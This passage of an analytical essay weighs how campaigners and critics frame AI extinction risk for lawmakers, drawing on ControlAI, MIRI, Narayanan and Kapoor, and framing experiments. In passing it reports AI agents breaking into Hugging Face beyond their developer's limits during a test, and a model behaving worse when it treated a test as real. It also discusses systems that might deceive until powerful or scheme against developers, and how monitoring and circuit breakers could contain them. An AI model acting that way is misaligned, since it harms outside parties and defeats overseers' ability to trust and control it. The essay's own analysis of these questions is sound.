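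Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, once wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He missed a chance to be candid about this when a US senator asked whether he had meant the effect on jobs. According to Miotti and colleagues, Altman didn't correct the senator and went on to talk about employment. A listener who later read the original sentence could reasonably wonder whether he had let other misunderstandings stand.

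Before it narrowed its message, ControlAI campaigned on a secondary issue, deepfakes, and this aroused the suspicion that Soares predicts. In *The spectre haunting the AI safety community* (2026), Gabriel Alfour, who devised ControlAI's present strategy, attacked other organisations for finding respectable reasons to avoid mentioning extinction. A reader replied that the deepfake campaign had seemed misleading, and guessed that its real purpose was to slow AI down. Alfour rejected this, and ControlAI says the campaign was sincere.

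This is still only an anecdote, from a forum whose readers care unusually strongly about candour. Ministers expect lobbyists to choose their points, so they would probably feel more deceived by an omission from a scientist who claimed to be giving a complete assessment than by one from a trade association. The trust argument also doesn't require anyone to begin with extinction. An adviser who spends twenty minutes on audits and two on loss of control has concealed nothing, nor has one who sincerely thinks bias matters more. The argument rules out only concealment, which some versions of the governance framing and the tactical version of the present-harms framing involve.

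### Private worry and public silence

Soares describes a dinner with an elected official where he encouraged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest suggested that future AIs might help Iran develop nuclear material. The official replied that his worries were much bigger. He feared that self-improving AI would wipe out humanity, and said it might start within three years. Soares also reports that members of Congress praised the book in private but would not yet endorse it publicly. Representative Brad Sherman later held up a copy at a congressional hearing and recommended it.

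A belief can be widespread without being common knowledge, which requires that everyone knows it is widespread, knows that the others know, and so on. Officials who are each worried may stay silent because each expects the rest to laugh. Whether they speak up can depend on one person. Suppose that 100 legislators are privately worried. One is willing to speak first, another will speak after one colleague has, a third after two have, and so on up to a legislator who waits for the other 99. The first speaks, which is enough for the second, and eventually all 100 have spoken. Now suppose that the second legislator waits for two colleagues instead of one. The first speaks and nobody follows. The legislators' private opinions are almost identical in the two cases, but an observer would think that they were alarmed in the first and indifferent in the second.

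ControlAI's strategy assumes that real parliaments work something like this. Its staff end each briefing by asking the lawmaker to support a public statement. García Martínez recalls that staffers and MPs warned her nobody would sign a text containing the word "extinction", but more than 100 British parliamentarians eventually did. The first few were the hardest to persuade. Support then grew in proportion to the number of briefings until it reached 40 or 50 parliamentarians. After that, supporters began introducing colleagues, and meetings became easier to get.

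One would expect this pattern if silence had been holding people back, but García Martínez mentions other possible causes. Sexualised deepfakes had made AI's harms more visible, AI's progress had begun to feel immediate, constituents were writing to their MPs, and the campaigners had had more practice.

Officials who break their silence may be worried about different things. At a roundtable of a US congressional subcommittee in April 2026, one member feared that federal workers were giving sensitive data to chatbots. Another asked about AI-generated pornographic images of real people, and a third worried that a model with moral scruples might stop the US military from using lethal force. The discussion did turn existential, according to *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Min, 2026), but whoever speaks first about AI may start a conversation about something other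 than extinction. Speaking first can also discourage others, because if colleagues ridicule the first speaker in public, everyone learns that speaking is risky.

### Speaking without embarrassment

Soares argues for speaking about the threat with confidence because people are good at reading social cues. He says a speaker who seems ashamed of believing that AI could kill everyone teaches listeners to treat the belief as shameful, while listeners are more likely to see an obvious and serious threat if the speaker treats it as one. He advises asking dismissive people what they know that Nobel laureates, the heads of AI companies and the field's most cited researchers do not.

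His evidence is the response to advance copies of the book, and he is fairly open about how selective it is. Most of the famous people he and Yudkowsky emailed without an introduction didn't reply, and most elected officials and most people working in AI declined to comment. But of about seven national security professionals they approached, five praised the book strongly, one gave a qualified endorsement and one had no time. The qualified endorsement came from Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first head of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center. He doubted that AI was on course to cause extinction, but acknowledged that this might be a failure of imagination and thought the book's proposals deserved serious consideration.

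These responses suggest that serious people will read a blunt argument, and Shanahan's shows that it can win some support from a reader who doesn't accept the conclusion. They are weak evidence on whether the book's confidence helped, because nobody gave a similar group a hesitant version, and people who agree to endorse a book aren't a fair sample of those who might have to act on it. The friend who had worked on SB 1047 was surprised by the endorsements but still doubted that a bolder bill would have done better in an earlier year.

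García Martínez, however, found that confidence is common in Parliament, where people are always trying to influence lawmakers, and that it often arouses suspicion. She advises speakers to show competence by knowing the details, stating how certain they are, and admitting when a question lies outside their expertise. A speaker can follow both her advice and Soares's by raising the subject without embarrassment and being candid about the uncertainty. Her advice is harder to reconcile with putting "everyone dies" in a title.

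The signatories of the 2023 statement agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. MIRI's *The Problem* goes much further, describing extinction as "the default outcome" if governments do not intervene to halt development. A speaker who cites the signatories in support of that view is using their authority to back a claim that many of them never made.

### Fatalism, missed forecasts and false precision

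Some people who hear that AI may kill everyone give up. One parliamentarian interrupted García Martínez to ask what he could do about it, since he could go home "very aware and still not know what to do." In her earlier account, García Martínez describes other listeners who point out that governments can't even keep videos of suicides off the internet. She replies that this is a reason to act before a technology is released, because nobody can uninvent it afterwards. She now also brings up practical steps much earlier in a meeting. ControlAI's *The Direct Institutional Plan* blames fatalism on the insiders who have privately accepted the risk for years and treated the race as inevitable.

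Critics also fear that frightening language will make some people desperate. After someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home in 2026, Chris Lehane of OpenAI and others in the industry blamed the rhetoric of "doomers", as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. An online account in the alleged attacker's name had posted about Yudkowsky and Soares's book. The posts are not evidence that the book caused the attack, and the attack has no bearing on whether such warnings are true. But it gives people who issue them another strong reason to offer lawful ways to act on them.

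The risk to credibility from failed forecasts is harder to deal with. A reader of *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* complained that Yudkowsky has no good record of predicting how AI would develop, and that his claim to know the endpoint without knowing the path looks like an evasion. Another reader compared the claim to climate science, where researchers can say something about 2100 without forecasting the weather two months ahead. The comparison is only partly convincing, because climate scientists can check their models against past climates and established physics, while nobody has a record of earlier superintelligences. To make the comparison work, MIRI would have to say which observations along the way would count against its view.

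Advocates can make their claims conditional so that an uneventful year does not refute them. In a written statement for a US Senate forum, MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, said that existing systems posed no existential threat, but that extinction was the most likely result of building AI smarter than people before learning how to align it with human intentions. However, a claim without a date creates little urgency, and campaigners often add one. Miotti's *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* (2026) opens with a warning from Jacob Coxon, an engineer who had just resigned from Anthropic, that those building superintelligence "believe it could kill us all by the end of the decade". If that has not happened by 2031, opponents will call it a failed prediction, even though Coxon said "could".

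A percentage can mislead in a similar way. Miotti and his co-authors at ControlAI put their chance of securing an international ban at about 10 percent with a yearly budget of $50 million, and about 30 percent with $500 million. According to a footnote, these figures are mostly gut feeling, informed by a list of barriers such as whether China would take part or could be deterred. A donor who missed the footnote might assume the figures came from a detailed model, and a minister who hears that AI has a 10 percent chance of causing extinction could easily make the same mistake.

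Campaigners can avoid this by giving no number, as the 2023 statement and ControlAI's statement for British lawmakers do. But "extinction risk" could then mean one chance in a million or nine in ten, and the right policy depends heavily on which. It would be more useful to give a rough range, call it a judgement, and say that informed people disagree widely about it. That follows García Martínez's advice about certainty, though it makes a weaker slogan.

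### Large demands and ordinary instruments

A minister may accept all this and still have no idea how to shut down an industry that operates in many countries. MIRI decided in 2024 to ask for what it thinks necessary anyway. It expects the usual bargaining to reduce most legislation to ineffective compromises, and thinks other organisations already offer the moderate version. It accepted that officials might discount it or stop inviting it in the short term, and hoped to keep a reputation for straight talk. This approach makes more sense for one organisation among many than for all of them, because losing a meeting does less harm if another organisation still gets one.

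*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* argues against this view, saying that years of messages about catastrophe have not produced laws. It cites a Gallup poll from October 2025 in which 80 percent of Americans wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if development slowed, and contrasts this with deregulation in the United States, a stalled bill in Britain and delays in the European Union. This is a fair challenge to anyone who thinks awareness is enough, but it doesn't show that the message caused the inaction, since ControlAI says most of the lawmakers it met had never heard anyone explain the risk of extinction. Critics of Alfour's essay made the more precise objection that signing a statement is easy for a politician, while passing a law that stops companies from making money requires much deeper conviction.

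Advocates of direct warning have responded by breaking their demands into measures that institutions can recognise. MIRI asks governments and companies to prepare an "off-switch" now, meaning the agreements, procedures and controls on computing power that would let them halt dangerous development later. Its technical governance team has drafted a treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes to stop dangerous advances while preserving access to today's safe applications. ControlAI's plan includes licences for advanced AI development, a ban on systems that automate AI research, and a requirement that companies show, before running a system, that it will not use forbidden capabilities. ControlAI has also drafted bills for Britain and the United States. Miotti says that an international ban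 would not need a global regulator, and wants a coalition of states to begin with bilateral agreements, which they could verify through their control of the supply of advanced chips.

García Martínez also borrows from the governance framing in her briefings, beyond the comparison with aircraft and medicines. When she opened by saying that AI poses an extinction risk, she found that the burden of proof fell on her, a policy adviser the lawmaker had never met. So she hands over the 2023 statement and lets the lawmaker read the list of signatories. She also tells lawmakers that a system doesn't have to be conscious or evil to scheme against its developers. Like the European code, she leaves those parts of the Terminator story out. She is willing to compromise on details, and advises campaigners to protect the main structure of a policy rather than lose all of it over a minor point.

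Such a briefing can therefore be hard to distinguish in tone from one that Amodei might approve of. ControlAI's statement for British lawmakers mentions the risk of extinction in its first sentence and ends by asking for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems, without mentioning a ban. But ControlAI is much less flexible about the outcome. It counts a lawmaker's speech or article as a success only if the lawmaker explicitly mentions extinction or preventing superintelligence, and it counts staff time spent promoting concern about job losses or autonomous weapons as a failure.

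## The case that the extreme scenarios are themselves the fiction

Other people who want action on AI think officials should concentrate on problems such as job losses, and that talk of extinction diverts attention from them. They use the language of standards, audits and liability because they think it describes AI accurately, not as a tactic.

Some critics of the extreme scenarios argue from the history of technology. They expect AI to change society a great deal, but only as fast as people and institutions can adopt it, which leaves time to keep it under control. Others argue that talk of extinction serves the political and financial interests of the companies that build AI. Few in either group call catastrophe impossible. Arvind Narayanan, the best-known defender of the argument from history, said in a 2026 interview with Yascha Mounk (*Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*)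 that existential threats were among the "valid things to worry about". Müller and Spielkamp, in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, say that AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit critical of the industry, takes long-term risks seriously but objects to the outsized attention superintelligence receives.

### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, both computer scientists at Princeton, set out their view in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so a technology can be normal in their sense and still transform society. They reject the idea that AI is like a separate species that people could control only through drastic policies or technical breakthroughs.

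In their argument about speed, they distinguish inventing AI methods from developing useful products and from people's decisions to adopt them. The benefits of electricity took nearly 40 years to show up in productivity figures, because factory owners had to redesign whole factories around production lines and change how they hired and trained workers. The need to avoid serious errors also slows progress. AlphaZero mastered chess in hours by playing against itself, while self-driving cars took more than two decades because developers could not safely let them learn at that pace on real roads.

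Slow adoption is a good reason to doubt that AI will abolish most jobs within two years, but a much weaker reason to doubt that it could cause a catastrophe. Kapoor and Narayanan concede in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a 2026 Knight First Amendment Institute essay, that an attacker can cause harm without waiting for organisations to adopt anything, so they need a separate argument about danger. On loss of control, they argue that a very capable system is dangerous only if it also has power, meaning the ability to change its surroundings. They would withhold that power through familiar engineering, such as giving the system access only to what its task requires, monitoring it, and installing circuit breakers that stop it when it crosses a limit.

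Narayanan and Kapoor also expect organisations to hand over power gradually. Their example is a robot sent to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it took the order literally and ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone trusted it with something important. A system might behave well until it had enough power to stop pretending, but Narayanan and Kapoor consider deception an engineering problem. They point out that developers can examine a model's internal workings and use other AI to help detect deception.

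But gradual trust works only if behaviour in small matters predicts behaviour in large ones. Amodei's example of a model that behaved worse once researchers made it treat a test as real is evidence that it may not. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, find a similar weakness in the argument that humanity will pass many checkpoints before a superintelligence could threaten it, such as deciding whether to give it weapons or switch it off. They think the later checkpoints offer little protection because a superintelligence would, by definition, be far better than people at planning and persuasion. Campaigners for a pause want to use the earlier checkpoints, before anyone has built such a system.

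Narayanan and Kapoor reply that superintelligence as people usually describe it is incoherent, and that AI will not be meaningfully more capable than people using AI. They predicted that it would not do much better than trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading others to act against their own interests. The prediction about persuasion matters a great deal, because circuit breakers and access controls would be far less effective if an AI could talk its operators out of their precautions.

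The 2025 essay calls catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced system acts against its developer's or user's intentions with disastrous results, by far the most speculative risk it considers. It calls a risk speculative if its true size might be zero and further research could settle the matter. In early 2025, for example, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and later measurements resolved the uncertainty. Nuclear war is not speculative in this sense, because more observation is unlikely to resolve the uncertainty. But the asteroid example shows that a speculative risk can deserve urgent investigation, so the AI Futures Project's *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* objects to creating this category and then giving it low priority.

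### Resilience against restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor favour resilience, which means preparing society to limit and absorb harm wherever it comes from. A model asked to write a persuasive email has no information about whether the email is for marketing or fraud, so they would rely on spam filters, secure browsers and staff training to catch fraud. They would screen orders for synthetic biology materials to guard against biological attacks. They oppose nonproliferation, meaning restrictions on who can have powerful models, partly because AI has no physical bottleneck like enriched uranium and competitors can catch up within months.

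Narayanan and Kapoor hope that people with different fears about AI can agree on transparency, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. But they think that releasing powerful models openly would spread defensive tools and prevent a few companies from gaining too much power if AI is a normal technology, and could let a superintelligence loose if it is not. Compromise between the two views doesn't help much in deciding whether to release those models openly.

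They also argue that a liberal state should not restrict freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. In their experience, many scholars opposed SB 1047 because its justification convinced only people who already shared its premises. Some opponents disliked the bill's obligations because they didn't believe the reason for them, which complicates the inference from SB 53's easy passage that the obligations themselves were the main objection. The liberal principle is attractive for most laws, but it is hard to apply to a danger that might kill everyone before the evidence convinces them.

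Even people who believe their framing is true have to choose a label. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) say that "AI as Technology" would ideally have been a better title, but it would not have told readers that they were offering an alternative to treating AI as exceptional. Some readers took "normal" to mean mundane, and Mounk told Narayanan that something on the scale of electricity still felt "pretty abnormal". "AI as Normal Technology" is a frame by Entman's definition, and Narayanan and Kapoor chose it partly for its effect.

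### Fast progress and slow institutions

In November 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan joined Rishi Bommasani in announcing a research organisation called STABL and restating their position. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. They still think the pace of its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on what AI is capable of.

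Kapoor and colleagues classify opinions about AI by whether people take its potential seriously and whether they take the obstacles to its effects seriously. In their view, many AI chief executives take only the potential seriously, as do some of the industry's strongest critics, who see slowing AI's capabilities as the main way to keep society safe. Others take only the obstacles seriously and want technology to fit existing professions and rules. Kapoor and colleagues want people to take both seriously. For example, if AI speeds up drug discovery, clinical trials will still take years, so they would ask how to make trials faster.

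In the restatement, they also take seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research, and they want to measure it. They describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended ones. In their first tests of open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the papers that AI agents produced. This is good evidence that those agents could not replace researchers, but it can't show how long the gap will last. The 2025 essay described AI's effect on real software engineering as apparently modest, but less than two years later AI writes most of the code at the leading companies.

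That change weakens the normal-technology view less than it might seem to. AI companies are the most eager users of their own products, and hospitals and courts will probably take much longer to adopt them. Narayanan and Kapoor also hold that many limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, so it cannot overcome them by improving its own design. Someone who fears takeover would answer that a system with unauthorised access to computers does not need a hospital's approval.

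### The distraction argument

O'Sullivan, in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, argues that the people making the loudest predictions about superintelligence are the ones building it, and that these predictions serve as "a strategy for power". He says that while officials debate a hypothetical machine, they are not discussing the Amazon warehouse worker whose movements an algorithm dictates. Mueller, in *The Myth of AGI*, attributes fears of artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually defined as AI that can perform any intellectual task a person can, to related fallacies. The subtitle of a later journal article, *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), calls AGI an illusion that "distorts and distracts digital governance".

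Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the distraction argument roughly as follows:

1. Talk of existential risk from AI increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for self-regulation, leads companies to frame public discussion around future risks, and leads politicians to focus legislation on future systems.
2. If it has these effects, it distracts from the real harms that AI causes today.
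3. Therefore it distracts from those harms.

The conclusion follows from the premises, which are both largely empirical. To establish the first, a critic must show that each trend exists and that talk of extinction caused it. Annual funding for generative AI rose almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but Swoboda and colleagues think ChatGPT more simply explains both the funding and the worry. They also point out that California's governor signed several bills on deepfakes and similar problems but vetoed SB 1047.

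Some evidence does support O'Sullivan. President Biden's executive order on AI mentioned civil rights and labour, but it placed its strongest duties on the developers of very large models. Britain set up a taskforce to study extreme risks. These examples show that some institutions concentrated on future systems, but not that warehouse workers would otherwise have received more protection. Brookings also found that policymakers had already moved away from existential risk by the Paris summit in 2025.

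The second premise is that attention to one danger comes at the expense of another. Survey experiments can test whether this is true of the public, but not whether it is true of a regulator with a fixed budget. Swoboda and colleagues call the distraction argument largely unsupported but accept that there may be some trade-offs, since cleaning biased material out of training data, for example, might do nothing to prevent extinction. One of the colleagues, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause. His affiliation is a good reason to check their evidence, but not to reject it.

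Müller and Spielkamp's version of the argument depends less on anyone's motives. They argue that if risk assessors multiply even a 1 percent chance of extinction by all the people who might ever live, the result outweighs any present concern, including human rights. This is a strong objection to counting distant generations that way, but people can worry about extinction without doing so, because a 1 percent chance of killing the roughly eight billion people alive today amounts to 80 million expected deaths. Their other objection, that the 1 percent would be only a personal judgement about something unprecedented, is harder to answer.

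### Who gains from a warning

Swoboda and colleagues treat corporate interest as part of the distraction argument, but it can stand alone:

1. AI companies profit from warnings that AI could end humanity, because the warnings make their products look powerful, make the companies look indispensable, and draw attention away from costly rules on present harms.
2. People who profit from a claim have a motive to make it whether or not it is true.
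3. Therefore warnings from AI companies are weak evidence that the danger is real.

This argument is reasonable, but it doesn't show that the danger is unreal, and its first premise needs evidence. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) compares AI companies with the cigarette makers who met in New York in December 1953 and decided to answer evidence of harm by calling for more research. AI executives instead talk about enormous future dangers. Kayser-Bril notes that none of the executives who called for a moratorium in 2023 abided by it, and that Ursula von der Leyen praised voluntary industry rules seconds after repeating the extinction warning. Months later, she pushed to weaken much of the AI Act.

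That sequence is consistent with a successful diversion, but also with a politician worrying about extinction and separately wanting to help European companies. The tobacco comparison is ambiguous too. Swoboda and colleagues observe that industries usually play down the dangers of their products, so an industry that advertises them may be unusually cunning or worried. Kayser-Bril doubts that the executives planned the strategy in a secret meeting, and thinks they more likely saw that the story worked and kept telling it.

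Many of the people issuing warnings don't fit the argument. The signatories of the 2023 extinction statement included academics and others with no AI company to promote. Geoffrey Hinton said he left Google that year so he could talk about AI's dangers without considering how this would affect the company, and Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic before issuing his warning. O'Sullivan would reply that money from philanthropists worried about AI also shapes what researchers study. That is a fair point about funded institutes, but it doesn't explain why someone would give up a job at an AI company.

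Müller and Spielkamp argue that extinction is a convenient risk for companies to discuss because it never threatens profits. Either AI stays controllable and business continues, or everyone dies and profits no longer matter. But this overlooks that frightened legislators may impose costly licences, liability or a ban in the meantime. Swoboda and colleagues therefore consider fear a risky strategy for a company that wants to avoid regulation. A company could still benefit from enough fear to attract investors and gain influence over policy, but not enough to stop its work. One could test this by comparing what companies say publicly about extinction with how they lobby on binding bills.

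Critics also say that stories about superintelligence narrow the choice of policies, because officials who think it is inevitable stop asking whether anyone should build it. *The Stories We Govern By* agrees, but argues that some critical scholarship also narrows the choice by treating AI's harms as so deeply embedded in society that regulation seems futile. The paper analyses only one text from each camp, so its argument is better read as a warning than as evidence of how common the problem is.

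### Racing toward the thing one fears

O'Sullivan accuses the companies of turning fear into a reason to hurry. Each says that if it slows down, a less careful competitor will build superintelligence, and so "speed becomes safety". A 2023 editorial in *Nature*, which Swoboda and colleagues discuss, similarly complains that portraying AI as all-powerful gives countries a reason to hurry, because no government wants its rival to have it first.

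Whether a warning has this effect depends on which part of it the audience believes. Suppose a government expects to gain *V* if it builds the system and keeps control, and to lose *L* if it loses control, which has probability *p*. Ignoring rivals, building it is worthwhile only if

(1 − *p*)*V* > *pL*.

A speech that calls AI all-powerful and uncontrollable raises *V* and *p* respectively, so it could encourage or discourage a race. Rivals make racing more attractive, because if China is going to build the system anyway, an American government that holds back may face much the same danger with no chance of the prize. Vance had roughly this worry about a pause.

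The race argument therefore applies best to executives who say that superintelligence is dangerous and that they are the right people to build it. It applies less well to MIRI, which says nobody would control a superintelligence. But MIRI can't stop listeners from remembering only that superintelligence would be powerful. Nobody has shown how often this happens, and Swoboda and colleagues find no evidence that talk of existential risk caused the surge in investment.

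### Why a fictional origin settles nothing

Kayser-Bril writes that the executives' claims owe more to popular images of *Terminator* and *The Matrix* than to facts. The historical connection with fiction is partly correct, since Turing cited *Erewhon* and Good took science fiction seriously. But using that connection to argue against the danger commits the genetic fallacy, judging a claim by its origin instead of the reasons for it. The chemist August Kekulé said he had found the ring structure of benzene after dreaming of a snake biting its tail. Nobody accepts or rejects the structure because of the dream. Similarly, a scenario's resemblance to a film is not evidence for or against it.

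The origin of a claim matters when a listener has no other evidence for it. Someone who fears AI only because an executive said to should consider the executive's interests, and someone who fears it only because of a vivid film should discount the film. This removes a reason to believe in the danger, but it isn't evidence against the danger.

*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) uses "fiction" more carefully. It calls AGI a "sociotechnical fiction", an imagined thing that people don't recognise as imagined because scientists and engineers produced it. It argues that AGI's promises lie too far in an undefined future for anyone to check, but keep investors interested in the meantime. This objection is about a lack of evidence, so evidence can answer it. *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent* (Tech Policy Press) cites a survey in which 76 percent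 of 475 AI researchers thought that scaling up the approaches of the time was unlikely to produce AGI. AI has since solved famous open problems in mathematics, so the survey is now better evidence of what researchers expected in 2025 than of what is possible. Still, O'Sullivan is right that since the middle of the last century, researchers have been promising human-level AI within a couple of decades.

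### Harm before release

Proponents of the normal-technology view had already proposed a response to this kind of attack when OpenAI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a security evaluation in July 2026. Earlier that year, Kapoor and Narayanan had written that AI might upset the balance between attackers and defenders, as the early internet did when 15-year-olds could bring down major websites. They wanted governments to help schools, hospitals and power grids find and repair their weaknesses, which would help against both criminals and AI agents that exceeded their instructions. In November, Kapoor and colleagues still described alignment as only one part of the defence and resilience as the most neglected part.

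The break-in is harder to reconcile with Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it, because these agents harmed an outside company while their developer was still testing them. Narayanan and Kapoor could keep the claim by counting any test that can reach outside systems as deployment. But they would then have to support more regulation inside the laboratories, whereas in their 2025 essay they mostly approved of regulators concentrating on how people use AI.

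Critics of the industry see the incident as an ordinary case of corporate accountability, in which a company ran a dangerous test and somebody else suffered the damage. A court can deal with that without deciding whether superintelligence is possible. But the incident also makes it harder to treat loss of control as a hypothetical future problem. The agents acted outside the limits their developer had set, and the harm was as current as the harm from a biased hiring decision.

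## Does talk of extinction cost a hearing? Experiments and lawmaker briefings

Each camp makes assumptions about how listeners react to the word "extinction", and researchers have tested some of them. A minister who hears the word from an adviser might not believe the warning, might believe it but still rank AI below hospitals and housing, might rank AI highly but oppose the law the adviser wants, or might support the law but do nothing to pass it. Belief, salience, policy support and action are therefore separate outcomes, and a message can do well on one and badly on another. Some studies that seem to contradict each other measured different outcomes.

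Most of the experiments tested the general public. The results are relevant to lawmakers, who care what voters think, but are much weaker evidence of how a minister or company director would react in a private meeting.

### Extinction headlines and beliefs

The largest study tested the distraction argument, that warnings about extinction draw attention away from present harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) describes three online survey experiments from 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them British and the rest American. Hoes and Gilardi registered their hypotheses in advance, so they could not choose them to fit the results. Except for a control group, which saw no headlines, each respondent read five news headlines with their opening lines, all about either catastrophic risks, present harms such as bias and misinformation,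 or AI's benefits. To keep the style constant, Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of the *New York Times*.

Respondents then rated how likely AI was to cause, or be capable of causing, various outcomes. On a scale from 1 to 5, the extinction headlines raised the ratings for catastrophic outcomes by 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. These increases are small, but we would expect no change or a fall if most people dismissed such warnings as science fiction. Some readers may still have dismissed them, since an average can rise even when a minority's ratings fall.

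Ratings for present harms did not fall on this measure. They rose by 0.18 points in the first experiment and by 0.12 in the third, although the rise in the third could easily have been chance once Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses they tested. People thought present harms more likely than catastrophic ones whichever headlines they read.

The results are less consistent on how serious people thought present harms would be if they happened. In the second experiment, readers of the extinction headlines rated this 0.42 points lower than the control group on a scale from 1 to 10, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance after the correction. In the third, which was larger and had each person rate every harm instead of one, readers of the extinction headlines rated it 0.11 points higher than the control group. The simple average of the two results is a fall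 of about 0.16 points. Extinction headlines may therefore distract people from present harms, but probably not much.

This is good evidence about what individuals believe shortly after reading the news. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as human, points out that it does not cover institutions. The experiments also compared readers with people who read nothing, and did not compare extinction headlines with articles about audits and liability. This limits what an adviser can learn from them, because an adviser has to present the issue in some way.

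A longer argument may have a larger effect, at least on people who choose to hear it. In March 2026 Nate Soares spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, drawing out his case and raising counterarguments, before the audience asked questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports how likely 89 of the roughly 180 people present thought AI was to cause extinction or something similarly bad if companies proceeded largely unimpeded. Their median estimate rose from around 50 percent before the event to around 70 percent after it. Of the 15 people who had previously heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs, and two lowered it.

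People who attend a talk with that title are not typical, and anyone who finds the idea ridiculous probably stayed away. In an earlier survey, AI researchers' median answer to a similar question was 5 percent. The study also had no comparison group that heard a different talk, listeners may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, and the speaker helped to write the study. Still, the result suggests that a blunt presentation can persuade newcomers who are willing to listen.

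### Fear, hope and credibility

Johanna, a master's student at Oxford, came closer to testing Amodei's complaint about tone. In an experiment reported on the Effective Altruism Forum, Johanna randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to one of three articles. All three explained that future AI could cause a catastrophe if someone misused it or it escaped control. One described only the dangers, another stressed promising efforts to reduce them, and the third moved from fear to hope.

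The fearful article raised people's estimate of the risk the most. In the control group, 2 percent gave existential risk from AI the highest of seven ratings, compared with 9 percent of those who read the fearful article. The share giving it the lowest rating was a third of the control group's. But readers also found the fearful article less credible, which reduced its effect. Amodei therefore seems right that an alarming tone loses some credibility, but in this experiment the fear raised people's estimates by more than the lost credibility lowered them.

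The articles' effects depended on the policy. Johanna asked about a federal agency that would regulate AI as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. All three articles increased support for it compared with the control group. Average support was highest among readers of the hopeful article, although the differences between the articles were small enough to be chance. Those readers were also more convinced that regulation would work, which is consistent with Kingdon's view that policymakers want a solution along with a problem. Support for a six-month pause in some AI development was highest among readers of the fearful article. A hopeful tone may therefore work as well as a fearful one in arguing for a regulator, but building support for stopping development probably requires making people afraid.

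Johanna also asked whether people intended to read more about the risks or start a conversation about them within six months. The fearful and hopeful articles both increased these intentions slightly. Nobody checked whether the conversations took place.

Johanna advises caution because the study tested many things without firm hypotheses. A commenter on the forum added that only one article represented each tone, so other differences between the articles could explain the results. The claims about why an article worked are even weaker, because Johanna randomized which article people read but not the emotions they felt. People who already worried about AI may have been more likely both to feel afraid and to support a pause. A more important limit for speakers deciding what to include is that every article described a catastrophe, so the experiment compares ways of presenting the worst case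 but does not test leaving it out.

### Jobs, children and the urge to act

Campaigners who want a popular movement need people to act. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested which messages Americans thought would make them most likely to do so, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. In October 2025, 1,063 people saw the messages four at a time and picked the most and least compelling of each four. Each person did this 15 times, so saw each message about three times on average.

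Messages about jobs scored highest, messages about children also did well, and messages about existential risk came last. According to the abstract, existential risk did worst in every demographic group, but in the detailed results it came worst or second worst in most groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

A ranking like this can't show that talk of extinction puts people off. Suppose that a message about jobs would persuade 30 people in 100 to sign a petition, a message about extinction would persuade 25, and the others would fall in between. Extinction would come last, just as it would if it persuaded nobody. To tell these cases apart, Trippenbach and colleagues would have needed to include a group that saw no message and to count signatures on a real petition. Their method also makes people choose between themes that a speaker can combine. The ranking is therefore more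 useful to a campaign that has room for only one slogan than to an adviser who has 45 minutes to brief a lawmaker.

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological explanations for the low score:

- **Avoiding thoughts of death.** According to terror management theory, reminders of mortality make people defensive, so they dismiss the message and hold on to what they already believe.
- **Misjudging exponential growth.** People intuitively underestimate anything that grows by compounding, so a scenario in which AI rapidly improves itself feels unrealistic.
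- **Lack of personal reference points.** People remember and engage with information more easily when they can relate it to their own lives, and nobody has lived through an AI takeover.

They acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence about AI for any of these explanations. The first fits their other results poorly, because messages about weapons of mass destruction also concern mass death and did moderately well. Internet searches about AI and suicide also rose far above searches for "AI extinction" after news reports of teenagers who had killed themselves. People may avoid thinking about their own deaths more than other people's, but the lack of reference points seems a better explanation. If that explanation is correct, the score for existential risk should improve once people have seen an AI system escape its limits.

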